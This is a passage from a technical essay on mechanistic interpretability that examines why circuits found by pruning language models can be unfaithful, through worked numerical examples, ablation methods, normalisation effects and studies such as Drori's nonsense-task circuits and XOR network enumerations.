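The assumption that the removed parts did nothing can also be false even when no parts are duplicated. A behaviour may depend on dozens or hundreds of nodes that each contribute a little. Pruning scores each node by how much performance drops when it is removed, so it can discard all of these nodes even if together they determine the answer.

### A margin of 5.0

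Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its margin (the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's) is the sum of contributions from its nodes. On a typical prompt, three strong nodes contribute 1.0 each and forty weak nodes contribute 0.05 each, for a margin of 5.0. Ablating a node sets its contribution to zero. A search that deletes every node with an effect below 0.1 keeps only the three strong ones. The margin falls to 3.0, but the circuit still chooses the right answer every time.

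On harder prompts, the strong nodes contribute a total of −1.0 and the weak nodes still contribute 2.0. The full model answers correctly with a margin of 1.0, but the circuit omits the weak nodes, so its margin is −1.0 and it answers incorrectly.

| | Typical prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, full model | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin, circuit | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability of the right answer, full model | 99.3% | 73.1% |
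| Probability of the right answer, circuit | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| Divergence of circuit from model | 0.028 | 0.46 |

The margin falls by 2.0 on both typical and hard prompts. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so it doesn't change on the typical prompts. The divergence, which compares the whole output distributions, is about 16 times larger on the hard prompts, where the drop in margin changes the answer.

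Averaging hides much of this. If 5% of the prompts are hard, the circuit's accuracy is 95% and its average divergence is 0.05. Its average cross-entropy is 0.11, below the target of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues usually prune to, so the circuit would pass despite being wrong on every hard prompt. Rescaling its logits wouldn't help. Multiplying them by 5/3 restores the margin of 5.0 on typical prompts but moves the margin on hard prompts from −1.0 to about −1.7.

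### Errors that the circuit doesn't make

Real circuits show a related pattern. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they used mean ablation and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. Edge Pruning, in the table below, learns a mask over edges.

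| Circuit | Size | Share of average margin recovered | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The model was wrong on 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one test set. A circuit could reproduce none of those errors and still agree with the model on more than 99% of the prompts.

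In the worked example, the omitted parts supply the right answer, but omitted parts can also push the model towards a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues added 63 omitted nodes, each an attention head at one token position, to Wang and colleagues' circuit. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of matching size had less effect. In one example, the restored nodes changed what the name movers attended to, and the circuit then gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

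One objection is that models tend to make errors when the margin is small, so almost any disturbance could change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had similarly small margins. On hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall, but only 46.7% of those with small margins. It matched 54.9% of the errors. The circuit was thus unreliable on small-margin answers, whether right or wrong, as expected from the worked example. On the indirect-object task, however, the gap between correct answers and errors remained even when their margins were similar.

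Giving errors more weight during the search helped only partly. When errors made up half the weight in ACDC's objective, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### A circuit for learning from examples

Some behaviours have hardly any strong nodes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026; not the OpenAI group of Gao and colleagues) studies how language models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A typical prompt has twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" or "bar", that depends on the type of sentence, such as whether it is about animals or food. The model must then label a final sentence. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats.

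In Qwen3-4B, the main model studied, middle-layer heads write the type of each sentence into the residual stream at that sentence's label. About ninety "reader" heads then find the labels whose type matches the final sentence and copy them. "Copier" heads in the last six layers convert most of the copied information into logits. About two dozen "brake" heads reduce support for the most recent label.

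No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Removing the most important reader reduced the margin by 0.09 nats, while removing twenty readers together reduced it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

The contrast was greater in Llama 3.2 3B. Of 288 heads tested one at a time, none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. But removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Pruning every head with an individual effect below 0.15 nats would have removed all the heads tested in both models.

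Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had named were enough. At the final token position in Qwen, they kept 79 of these heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt that used the same two labels. All earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

The 79 heads reportedly keep about 60% of the margin. With rare labels such as "zorp", the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats. With labels such as "foo", it fell from 0.55 to 0.27 nats, so the heads kept closer to half. Keeping a similar number of randomly chosen heads left at most 0.16 nats, about the same as keeping none.

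Much of the missing margin came from the first twenty layers. Removing all the unnamed heads there lowered the margin by 0.29 nats with rare labels and 0.16 with the others. But when Gao and Gao tested all 640 heads in those layers individually, 636 changed the margin by no more than 0.02 nats. Adding the four strongest to the circuit recovered little of the lost margin. They describe the remainder as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each, with no identifiable part.

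Adding up single-head effects doesn't predict the joint effect either. On prompts with rare labels, removing the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 one at a time had effects that almost cancelled, adding up to a 0.01 nat increase in loss, but removing them together raised the loss by 0.36 nats. Removing some of the heads helped only when the others were present.

Gao and Gao tested whether the weaker readers only amplify a signal that a few strong ones already carry. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers raised the loss by 0.89 nats with rare labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other heads carry information that these three lack.

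### Scores above 100%

Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were ordinary words. The resulting 189-head circuit did better than the full model on the original prompts. Its margin was more than twice the full model's with both kinds of label, 1.26 nats higher with rare labels and 0.89 nats higher with the others. Many of the late heads still outside the circuit reduce the correct answer's margin, so removing them increases it.

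A circuit that scores above 100% must omit parts that lower the model's score. Suppose the worked example also has ten opposing nodes that contribute −0.2 each. The full margin is now 3.0 + 2.0 − 2.0 = 3.0. A circuit with all the strong and weak nodes but none of the opposing ones has a margin of 5.0, or 167% of the model's. This circuit does better at the task than the model, but it is an incomplete account of the model because it leaves out the opposing nodes.

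A circuit can score exactly 100% while leaving out even more of the computation. If the search drops both the forty weak nodes and the ten opposing ones, the three strong nodes give a margin of 3.0, which matches the full network's margin exactly even though fifty working nodes are missing.

Removing Qwen's 24 brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then favoured whichever label came last, because the readers themselves attend more to recent examples. A circuit that omitted the brakes would therefore look more capable on average, but its answers would depend more on the order of the examples.

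Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the benchmark for circuit-finding methods, separate the two goals that scores like these mix up. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards a method for finding parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which penalises a circuit for exceeding the model as well as for falling short. Only the second is suitable if the aim is to explain the model, although it still can't detect omissions that cancel.

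Gao and Gao call their circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there no longer reduces performance. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, however, a circuit with twice the model's margin is incomplete even before any components are removed from it.

Gao and Gao are more cautious about minimality. No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model, and they say their account differs from a sparse circuit in this respect. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which is easier to pass than a test of whether each component is necessary on its own. They describe groups of heads by the direction each group reads or writes, and check that this direction matters more than random ones.

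### What a larger size penalty removes first

The worked example, without the opposing nodes, shows why weak contributions disappear early. Suppose that every prompt is typical and that the search minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty λ for each node it keeps. Removing one weak node from the full model raises the cross-entropy by about 0.0003, so the search starts to drop weak nodes when λ exceeds that amount. It has dropped all forty by λ = 0.0023, but it doesn't drop a strong node until λ reaches about 0.078, more than thirty times higher.

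The search removes opposing nodes even earlier, because removing one lowers both the task loss and the size penalty. It would remove them even without a size penalty, unless the objective measures divergence from the full model.

Pruning can also worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, with little increase in cross-entropy. Once a circuit has a margin of 3.0, raising it to 5.0 increases the probability of the right answer only from 95.3% to 99.3%, so all forty weak nodes together reduce cross-entropy by just 0.042 nats on a typical prompt.

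Pruning hurts performance on rare inputs because the objective averages the loss over prompts. A node that lowers the loss by one nat on one prompt in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.001 nats, so a penalty of 0.002 removes it.

Published curves of performance against circuit size often show this long tail. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used EAP-IG to find indirect-object circuits in a graph of 32,491 edges. For the model with standard training, the curve flattened after the circuit recovered 85 to 90% of the behaviour, and recovering the rest took a much larger circuit. An adversarially trained model's curve kept climbing steeply over the same range, so the tail depends on the training as well as the task. Gao and colleagues could make circuits in their weight-sparse models as accurate as they liked, but only by adding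 edges.

*Failure by Interference* (2025) reports results for a task in which the model must close one or more parentheses. The table shows how many attention heads a circuit needed to recover at least 90% of the model's performance. Each head is counted separately at each token position, and the circuit includes all the MLPs.

| Model | One parenthesis | Two parentheses | Three parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
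| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 |
| GPT-2 large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 24 | 50 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31 | 23 | 5 |

In GPT-2 small, one head is enough for two parentheses, but three parentheses require more than a thousand. A circuit found on the easier version would therefore be a poor guide to the harder one. CodeLlama shows the opposite trend, so harder versions of a task don't always need larger circuits.

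### Skills without a location

A network may also have no small set of nodes dedicated to a given skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied this in small networks trained on an artificial task. Each input contains control bits, which select groups of other bits, and the network must report whether the number of ones in the selected groups is odd or even. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of such problems, then tried to keep one skill and delete the other by pruning neurons.

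Accuracy on the skill to be kept usually fell quickly. Another 1,000 steps of training could restore it, which is too few to learn the skill from scratch, so some of its mechanism had survived. But in many networks, further training could also partly restore the skill that was supposed to be deleted. The two skills were much more entangled in some training runs than in others, depending on the random seed.

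Suitable training can reduce this entanglement and make a skill local. When Michaud and colleagues trained a network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could prune more of it and could no longer recover the other skill. However, the researcher then has a different network from the one that needed explaining.

The same researchers pruned Llama 3.2 1B for predicting Python code. Removing even a small share of the MLP neurons quickly raised the loss. In another test, they removed the 50% of neurons and 20% of residual stream dimensions with the lowest attribution scores, then retrained the model. After 5,365 steps, it matched the original loss of about 1.3 nats. A model pruned at random reached 1.301 nats at the same step.

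Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the relevant features aren't located in separate "Python" neurons. This is fairly weak evidence, because retraining can rebuild a computation in new places. The attribution scores were also a poor guide to the measured effects for residual dimensions. The logarithms of the two correlated at only 0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better.

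### Upkeep or task computation

The weak remainder might not be computing anything about the task. Later layers expect a residual stream of a certain size, with certain constant offsets, and hundreds of heads may help to maintain it. Ablating them would then hurt performance much as a drop in voltage would, and a circuit diagram could reasonably leave them out. (Normalisation complicates matters further, since it amplifies whatever is left.)

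Some evidence supports this view. When Gao and Gao replaced the unnamed heads with averages from ordinary text, their chosen heads preserved no more of the margin than random heads did. The replacements had moved the residual stream far from anything the late layers normally receive. Li and Subramani measured low specificity for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, which also suggests that some of the performance lost on a task under ablation is not specific to that task.

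A more direct test is to replace the weak nodes' activations with values from two kinds of donor prompt, one with the same correct answer and one with the opposite answer. Both come from the same task, so they should supply normal upkeep. In the worked example, the same-answer donor leaves the margin at 5.0 whether the forty weak nodes compute the answer or provide only upkeep. The opposite-answer donor also leaves it at 5.0 if they provide only upkeep, but lowers it to 1.0 if they compute the answer, because their contribution changes from +2.0 to −2.0.

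Gao and Gao came close to running this test by mistake in their first experiment. They took the replacement activations from a prompt with the same sentences and rule but a different pair of labels. The 79-head circuit then scored 0.49 nats above the full model on labels such as "foo", compared with 0.28 nats below it when the donor prompt was properly matched. This difference suggests that the omitted heads carried information about the answer, although the change of labels may also have contributed.

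When the labels were ordinary words, replacing the unnamed heads with values from another prompt reduced performance by 0.5 to 0.9 nats more than replacing them with averages. With arbitrary labels, there was no such extra reduction. Gao and Gao conclude that the unnamed heads carry evidence about the answer when the labels are ordinary words but not when they are arbitrary. The balance between upkeep and computation can therefore differ between two versions of the same task.

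Upkeep also does not easily explain the errors in the indirect-object task. Restoring a normal residual stream might make a circuit more accurate in general, but the 63 nodes that Zhang and colleagues restored caused the circuit to fail on many of the same prompts as the full model.

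## When a pruned circuit works differently from the model

The third premise is that the kept nodes do the same job in the full model as in the pruned circuit. A node's activation depends on its inputs, so removing some of those inputs can change what the node computes. Pruning searches many combinations of removals for one that gives the right output with few nodes. The resulting circuit may compute that output in a way that the full model never does.

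### Building a mechanism by removing parts

An invented model continues "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and the same sentence about Leo with "he". Three channels reach its output:

| Channel | After a female name | After a male name | Effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | 6 | raises "she" and "he" |
| P | 3 | −3 | raises "she", lowers "he" |
| Q | 0.5 | −0.5 | raises "when", lowers "is" |

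Each channel moves the logits by its own value. After a female name, "she" gets a logit of 9, "he" 3, "when" 0.5 and "is" −0.5, so the model predicts "she" with a probability of 99.7%. Q is a weak stray connection, the kind interference weights produce, and it makes almost no difference.

Now a researcher prunes this model for a task it can't do, predicting "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. The search sets R and P to zero and keeps Q. Before computing the logits, the model normalises the channels by dividing them by their overall length and multiplying by a constant. In the full model the length is √(6² + 3² + 0.5²), or 6.73. If the constant is also 6.73, normalisation leaves the full model's values unchanged. In the circuit the length is 0.5, so normalisation multiplies Q by about 13 and brings it to 6.73. The circuit then predicts "when" with a probability of 99.8%. The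 full model doesn't do this task, even though it contains Q and pruning changed none of the weights.

A pruned circuit can also give the right answer because its errors cancel. Suppose that ablating any one of fifteen nodes raises the margin by 0.5, ablating any one of another fifteen lowers it by 0.5, and these effects add. Of the roughly one billion ways to choose which nodes to ablate, about 155 million leave the margin unchanged. Ablating all thirty is one of them, and the size penalty favours it. On prompts of another kind, ablating each of the first fifteen might still raise the margin by 0.5, while ablating each of the others lowers it by only 0.2. The circuit's margin would then be 4.5 higher than the model's.

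A commenter on the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes similar behaviour in graphs from parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights instead of its activations. The commenter argues that in a large enough graph, one can get almost any result with very few nodes by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel.

### Masks on untrained networks

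Research on image classifiers had already shown that a search can greatly improve a network's accuracy just by removing weights. An untrained network with random weights recognises handwritten digits about 10% of the time, which is chance. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) raised this to 80% without training the weights, by setting some of them to zero. They chose which weights to remove by training a copy of the network, so the selection carried some information from training.

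Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched directly for which weights to keep. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30% in each layer, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent while leaving the weights at their random values. Pruned this way, a large untrained image network, Wide ResNet-50, reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. This matches a trained ResNet-34, which is smaller than the full Wide ResNet-50 but has slightly more weights than the pruned one. Training all of Wide ResNet-50's weights gives 78.1%.

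Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each has a tiny chance q of performing well and there are S of them, the chance that none does is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible selections is largest. Wider networks also gave better subnetworks, even with the same number of kept weights.

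These masks choose among individual weights, so they have far more freedom than node masks. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 60 million bits, while specifying 30 nodes out of 10,000 takes about 290. But masks over whole units can also make a random network fairly accurate. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), a network with random weights classified 91.9% of handwritten digits correctly when training could only switch units off, and 93.4% when it could only adjust the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. A search that uses mean ablation has some of both kinds of freedom, because it chooses which nodes to ablate and each ablated node passes a constant to later nodes.

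If a language task has only two possible answers and a handful of names, a pruning method may be able to solve it with very little freedom to choose which parts of the model to keep. The resulting circuit may then work differently from the model. Conmy and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they tested pruning methods on reset networks. Some methods made progress on the task even though these networks had no trained ability to find.

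### A circuit for a nonsense task

Jacob Drori looked for the same problem in trained models. His post, published by February 2026, replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues and examines the circuits more closely. He trained four two-layer transformers, one dense and three weight-sparse, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories, then pruned them for three tasks. In the first, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with a pronoun that matches the name. In the second, it completes a prompt with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", with a pronoun that matches the first name. In the third, it decides whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

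The original findings mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, and on the punctuation task two of the three sparse models did. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. In one of them, an attention head adds positive values from words such as "do" and negative values from pronouns, weighting earlier words more heavily. The total is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", which separates questions from statements.

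Drori then changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Neither word makes sense after "when leo went to the woods,". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or about 95% probability on the target word. The task didn't restrict the choice to two options, so the circuit had to put the target word ahead of every other word in the vocabulary.

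The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. The model probably does represent the gender of the name, and the extra nodes may be there because the search had to find an unusual way to connect it to "is" and "when". Even so, 30 nodes is a small circuit, and its loss is well below the 0.15 that Gao and colleagues usually aim for. A 30-node circuit with a low loss is therefore not enough to show that this model can do the task, let alone to explain how it does it.

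### Kept nodes that change jobs

Circuits for real tasks had a related fault. In one circuit for the first pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. A head sets its attention by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. Pruning removed every query and key node, so in the circuit all the comparisons give the same score and the head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens.

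The circuit works anyway because the value nodes it kept, which determine what the head copies, respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An even average over eight tokens contains one eighth of the signal from the name and almost nothing else. Drori says this mechanism was not available to the full model, presumably because the head's other value nodes would have added signals from the other words. A researcher who read the circuit diagram would conclude that the head averages over the sentence, but in the full model it looks up the name.

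Single nodes changed as well, and Drori gives three examples:

- A node in a circuit for the two-name task is negative on female names. In the full model, the same node is positive on male names.
- Another node in a two-name circuit signals the gender of the first name at the end of the prompt, and the circuit uses it to choose the pronoun. In the full model, its activation at that position doesn't depend on the first name.
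- A node in a punctuation circuit separates questions from statements. In the full model, its activation on the last token doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

The change in the first node may be fairly harmless. If its value is close to zero on names of the other gender in both the circuit and the full model, a later node that reads it gets the same difference between male and female names, with a different offset. The other two nodes must do something different in the full model than in the circuit. These labels fail on the task's own prompts, whereas a label such as "nesting depth" failed only on unusual inputs.

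Pruning could give a node a meaning that it doesn't have in the full model. Suppose two heads write to the node, one adding g and the other subtracting g, where g is +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one. In the full model, these cancel and the node is always zero. If pruning removes the second head, the node equals g, so it perfectly detects the name's gender.

Ordinary compression provides a more drastic example. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed 30% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2, selecting them by the size of their weights. All 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit remained, but the contributions of the name mover heads changed sign. The model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names. This shows that a head's effect can reverse even when the head itself is unchanged,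 but it is weak evidence of how often circuit searches go wrong, because the pruning was not meant to preserve the task.

### Wrong answers outside the pruning set

If a circuit computes its answer differently from the model, the two should disagree on some inputs. Drori tested this with the two-name task. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well. A circuit could output the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The rules give opposite answers when both names have the same gender.

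The full model, a sparse one with 3,072 residual channels, gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, compared with 0.89 on the kind of prompt used for pruning. It must therefore rely mostly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. He shows the results in a histogram without counting the failures, but the largest cluster of them is at zero. A score near zero means that the circuit consistently applies the wrong rule, because a circuit that had only lost information would score around 0.5, the same as guessing.

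The wrong rule might still have a small part in the full model. A probability of 0.89 corresponds to a margin of about 2.1, and 0.81 to about 1.45. If the effects of the two rules add up, the first name contributes about 1.8 and the second about 0.3. These figures are rough because averages of probabilities don't convert exactly into margins. In that case, pruning would have isolated a minor influence and amplified it until it could do the task alone, and the circuit would still give a wrong account of what determines the model's answer.

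Other circuit searches seem more stable. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), five runs on the indirect-object task in Llama 3.2 1B gave highly consistent circuits. But this consistency is not evidence that the circuits match the model on other inputs, since every run could produce a circuit that follows the same wrong rule.

Researchers had reported failures on ordinary inputs before. Gao and colleagues cite *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman et al., 2024) as a warning that a plausible explanation may not match a model's computation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small can fail systematically on harmless inputs. Such a failure alone doesn't show whether the circuit uses the model's mechanism with some contributions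 missing or uses another mechanism altogether. Drori's test can distinguish these possibilities because he knew in advance which answer the wrong rule would give.

### Freezing the normalisation

Drori suspected that real circuits relied on normalisation to succeed, as the invented model at the start of this section did. He found that the residual stream after the last layer was smaller in the pruned models than in the full ones, so the final normalisation scaled it up by a larger factor. If many nodes in the full model each push slightly towards the right answer, a circuit can keep only a few of them, and normalisation can compensate by amplifying their effect.

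To prevent this, he ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers it divided by, and made the pruned model divide by the same numbers. In the invented model, freezing these numbers would leave Q at 0.5 and lower the probability of "when" from 99.8% to 39%. In the real models, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Amplification had evidently been making up for much of the computation that pruning had removed.

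Freezing did not reliably give better circuits, though. With freezing, circuits for the two-name task generalised better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in a smaller model with 1,024 channels, which surprised Drori. He still considers freezing the right thing to do. He suggests that an unlucky choice of pruning settings may explain the worse result, because he tuned the settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs.

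Freezing the normalisation also does not prevent amplification by the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to a circuit's final logits, because that scale is applied after normalisation. In the invented model, a scale of 13 would still restore the nonsense answer.

### The defence of mean ablation

Drori uses zero ablation for all the circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues use mean ablation. Drori switched because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, though a commenter on the post reports generally finding the opposite. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

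The invented model suggests why the mean could be safer. R has a value of 6 on the task prompts. Suppose it averages 1 over general text, while P and Q average 0. Mean ablation then sets R to 1, which keeps "she" and "he" ahead of "when". It also leaves the residual stream vector longer, so normalisation amplifies Q less. The probability of "when" is then only 2%, so the search would have to find another way to do the nonsense task.

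Chan and colleagues object that mean ablation pushes the model into states it would never normally reach, with unpredictable effects on the score. Gao and colleagues reply that such states matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that even then, leaving the normal range should hurt performance much more often than it helps. So mean ablation may make a good circuit look worse than it is, but it is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable.

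That is a reasonable expectation for ablations picked at random, but a pruning algorithm searches for the exceptions. A model with 1,000 nodes has about 10³⁰¹ combinations of ablations, and even if only one in a billion improves the score, a search guided by gradients may still find one. The nonsense task is an example. There is no reason for the full model to follow "when leo went to the woods," with "is", so the circuit's success must come from ablations that improved the score by moving the model out of its normal behaviour.

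This undermines the general argument more than it undermines the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because nobody involved reports results for the nonsense task with mean ablation. If the nonsense task needed many hundreds of nodes under mean ablation, their defence would look much stronger. If it needed about 30, low loss would be as weak a sign of faithfulness in their models as in Drori's.

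The replacement value can also be part of the search. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a node with whichever constant gives the lowest loss, and finds smaller and more accurate circuits than earlier kinds of ablation do. This arguably measures a node's importance more fairly, because the best constant does the least incidental damage. But it also adds another quantity to adjust during the search, and adjusting constants was enough to make a random network recognise digits. The forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways ablation experiments vary and reports that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices.

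### What deleting a circuit can establish

As a second safeguard, Gao and colleagues deleted the circuit from the full model, and performance on the task collapsed. They repeated the test with circuits of different sizes, and the model did slightly worse as the deleted circuit grew. They use the test partly to answer another of Chan and colleagues' objections, that averaging can remove variation the model relies on.

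This test would reject the nonsense circuit. The full model can't do the nonsense task, so deleting the circuit would leave the model's performance about as bad as before. The test therefore rules out circuits for abilities the model doesn't have.

Deleting the circuit's nodes from the full model is a much less useful test when the model has the ability but the circuit uses a different mechanism. In Drori's pronoun circuit, the value nodes carry the gender of the name. Deleting them from the full model would probably ruin its choice of pronoun too, whether the attention head looks up the name or averages over the sentence. The circuit with the wrong rule for two names may use the same pronoun nodes as the correct rule, so deleting those would also do damage. A collapse in the full model's performance therefore doesn't show that the nodes do the same job there as in the circuit.

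Observing the kept nodes inside the full model is more informative, and Gao and colleagues did some of this. In their string-closing circuit, the attention query appears to be constant, much like the even attention in Drori's pronoun circuit. To check this, they fixed the query at a constant value in the full model and tested it on all kinds of code. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. For the bracket circuit, the trick with very long lists also worked on the model before pruning. These results are good evidence that both circuits share at least part of their mechanism with the full model, and neither result depends on the argument about mean ablation. Gao and colleagues still say that their circuits are not fully faithful by stricter standards.

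Drori also tried the reverse of the deletion test. He ranked the full model's nodes by how much the loss rose when he ablated each one, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at missed many of them. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only keep later activations in their normal range.

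### The search or the model

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm, which he calls flawed. Weight-sparse training could still produce models that are easier to understand, and a better search might find faithful circuits in them. But the main evidence that sparse models are easier to understand is that their circuits are smaller, and the same algorithm measured those circuits. Drori therefore suggests repeating the comparison with a search that also rewards faithfulness. (One candidate is to let an adversary choose which of the omitted nodes to ablate, as in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).)

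His own evidence is also limited to small models, with two layers and at most 1.4 million nonzero weights. The three altered nodes are examples, and he doesn't estimate how common such changes are. Larger models might make the problem worse because a search has more nodes to choose from, but more demanding tasks would rule out more wrong mechanisms.

Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits, because the procedure that prunes them doesn't directly minimise the loss on the task, but he says someone should check this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason for doubt, using a small model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single-step computations, but still matched the model's behaviour. In that case the mechanism was wrong before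 any pruning, because training the transcoder is also an optimisation.

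## Different circuits for the same behaviour

The fourth premise is that no other circuit reproduces the behaviour as well. If two circuits reproduce it equally well but share few edges, there is no particular reason to treat either as the explanation. Some variation is expected, since a search may keep either input of an OR gate, and Drori's repeated pruning runs gave circuits that followed different rules. But researchers who have measured this variation disagree about whether it arises because a model has several mechanisms for one behaviour or because a search can isolate a single mechanism in many ways.

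### Every explanation of a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 made no errors.

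They then tried to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates. A reading sets a cut-off for each neuron, treating activations above it as 1 and those below as 0. The reading is valid if each neuron's value follows from its inputs through a single gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. They counted a match as perfect if swapping activations between inputs always changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

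These counts overstate the variety somewhat. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. One neuron is a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) in half of the readings and a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0) in the rest. The cut-offs are −0.003 and 0.321, so the neuron's activation evidently falls in steps as more inputs turn on, and the label depends on which steps the cut-off falls between. Describing the neuron as counting its active inputs would cover both readings.

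Some of the algorithms also differ only in notation. Four of the 56 formulas the researchers tested on this network matched it perfectly. Two of the four amount to "A or B, but not both" and "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each neuron counts as true. Other differences are real, such as which of two neurons stands for "A or B".

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left the network with less spare capacity. These results are therefore hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger but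 also learn far more tasks.

Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. This matters to someone who wants to know which computation the network performs, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models. In their main task, a model must copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again, after which the model must predict the target. They varied how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, with fresh prompts, in five Pythia models with 70 million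 to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

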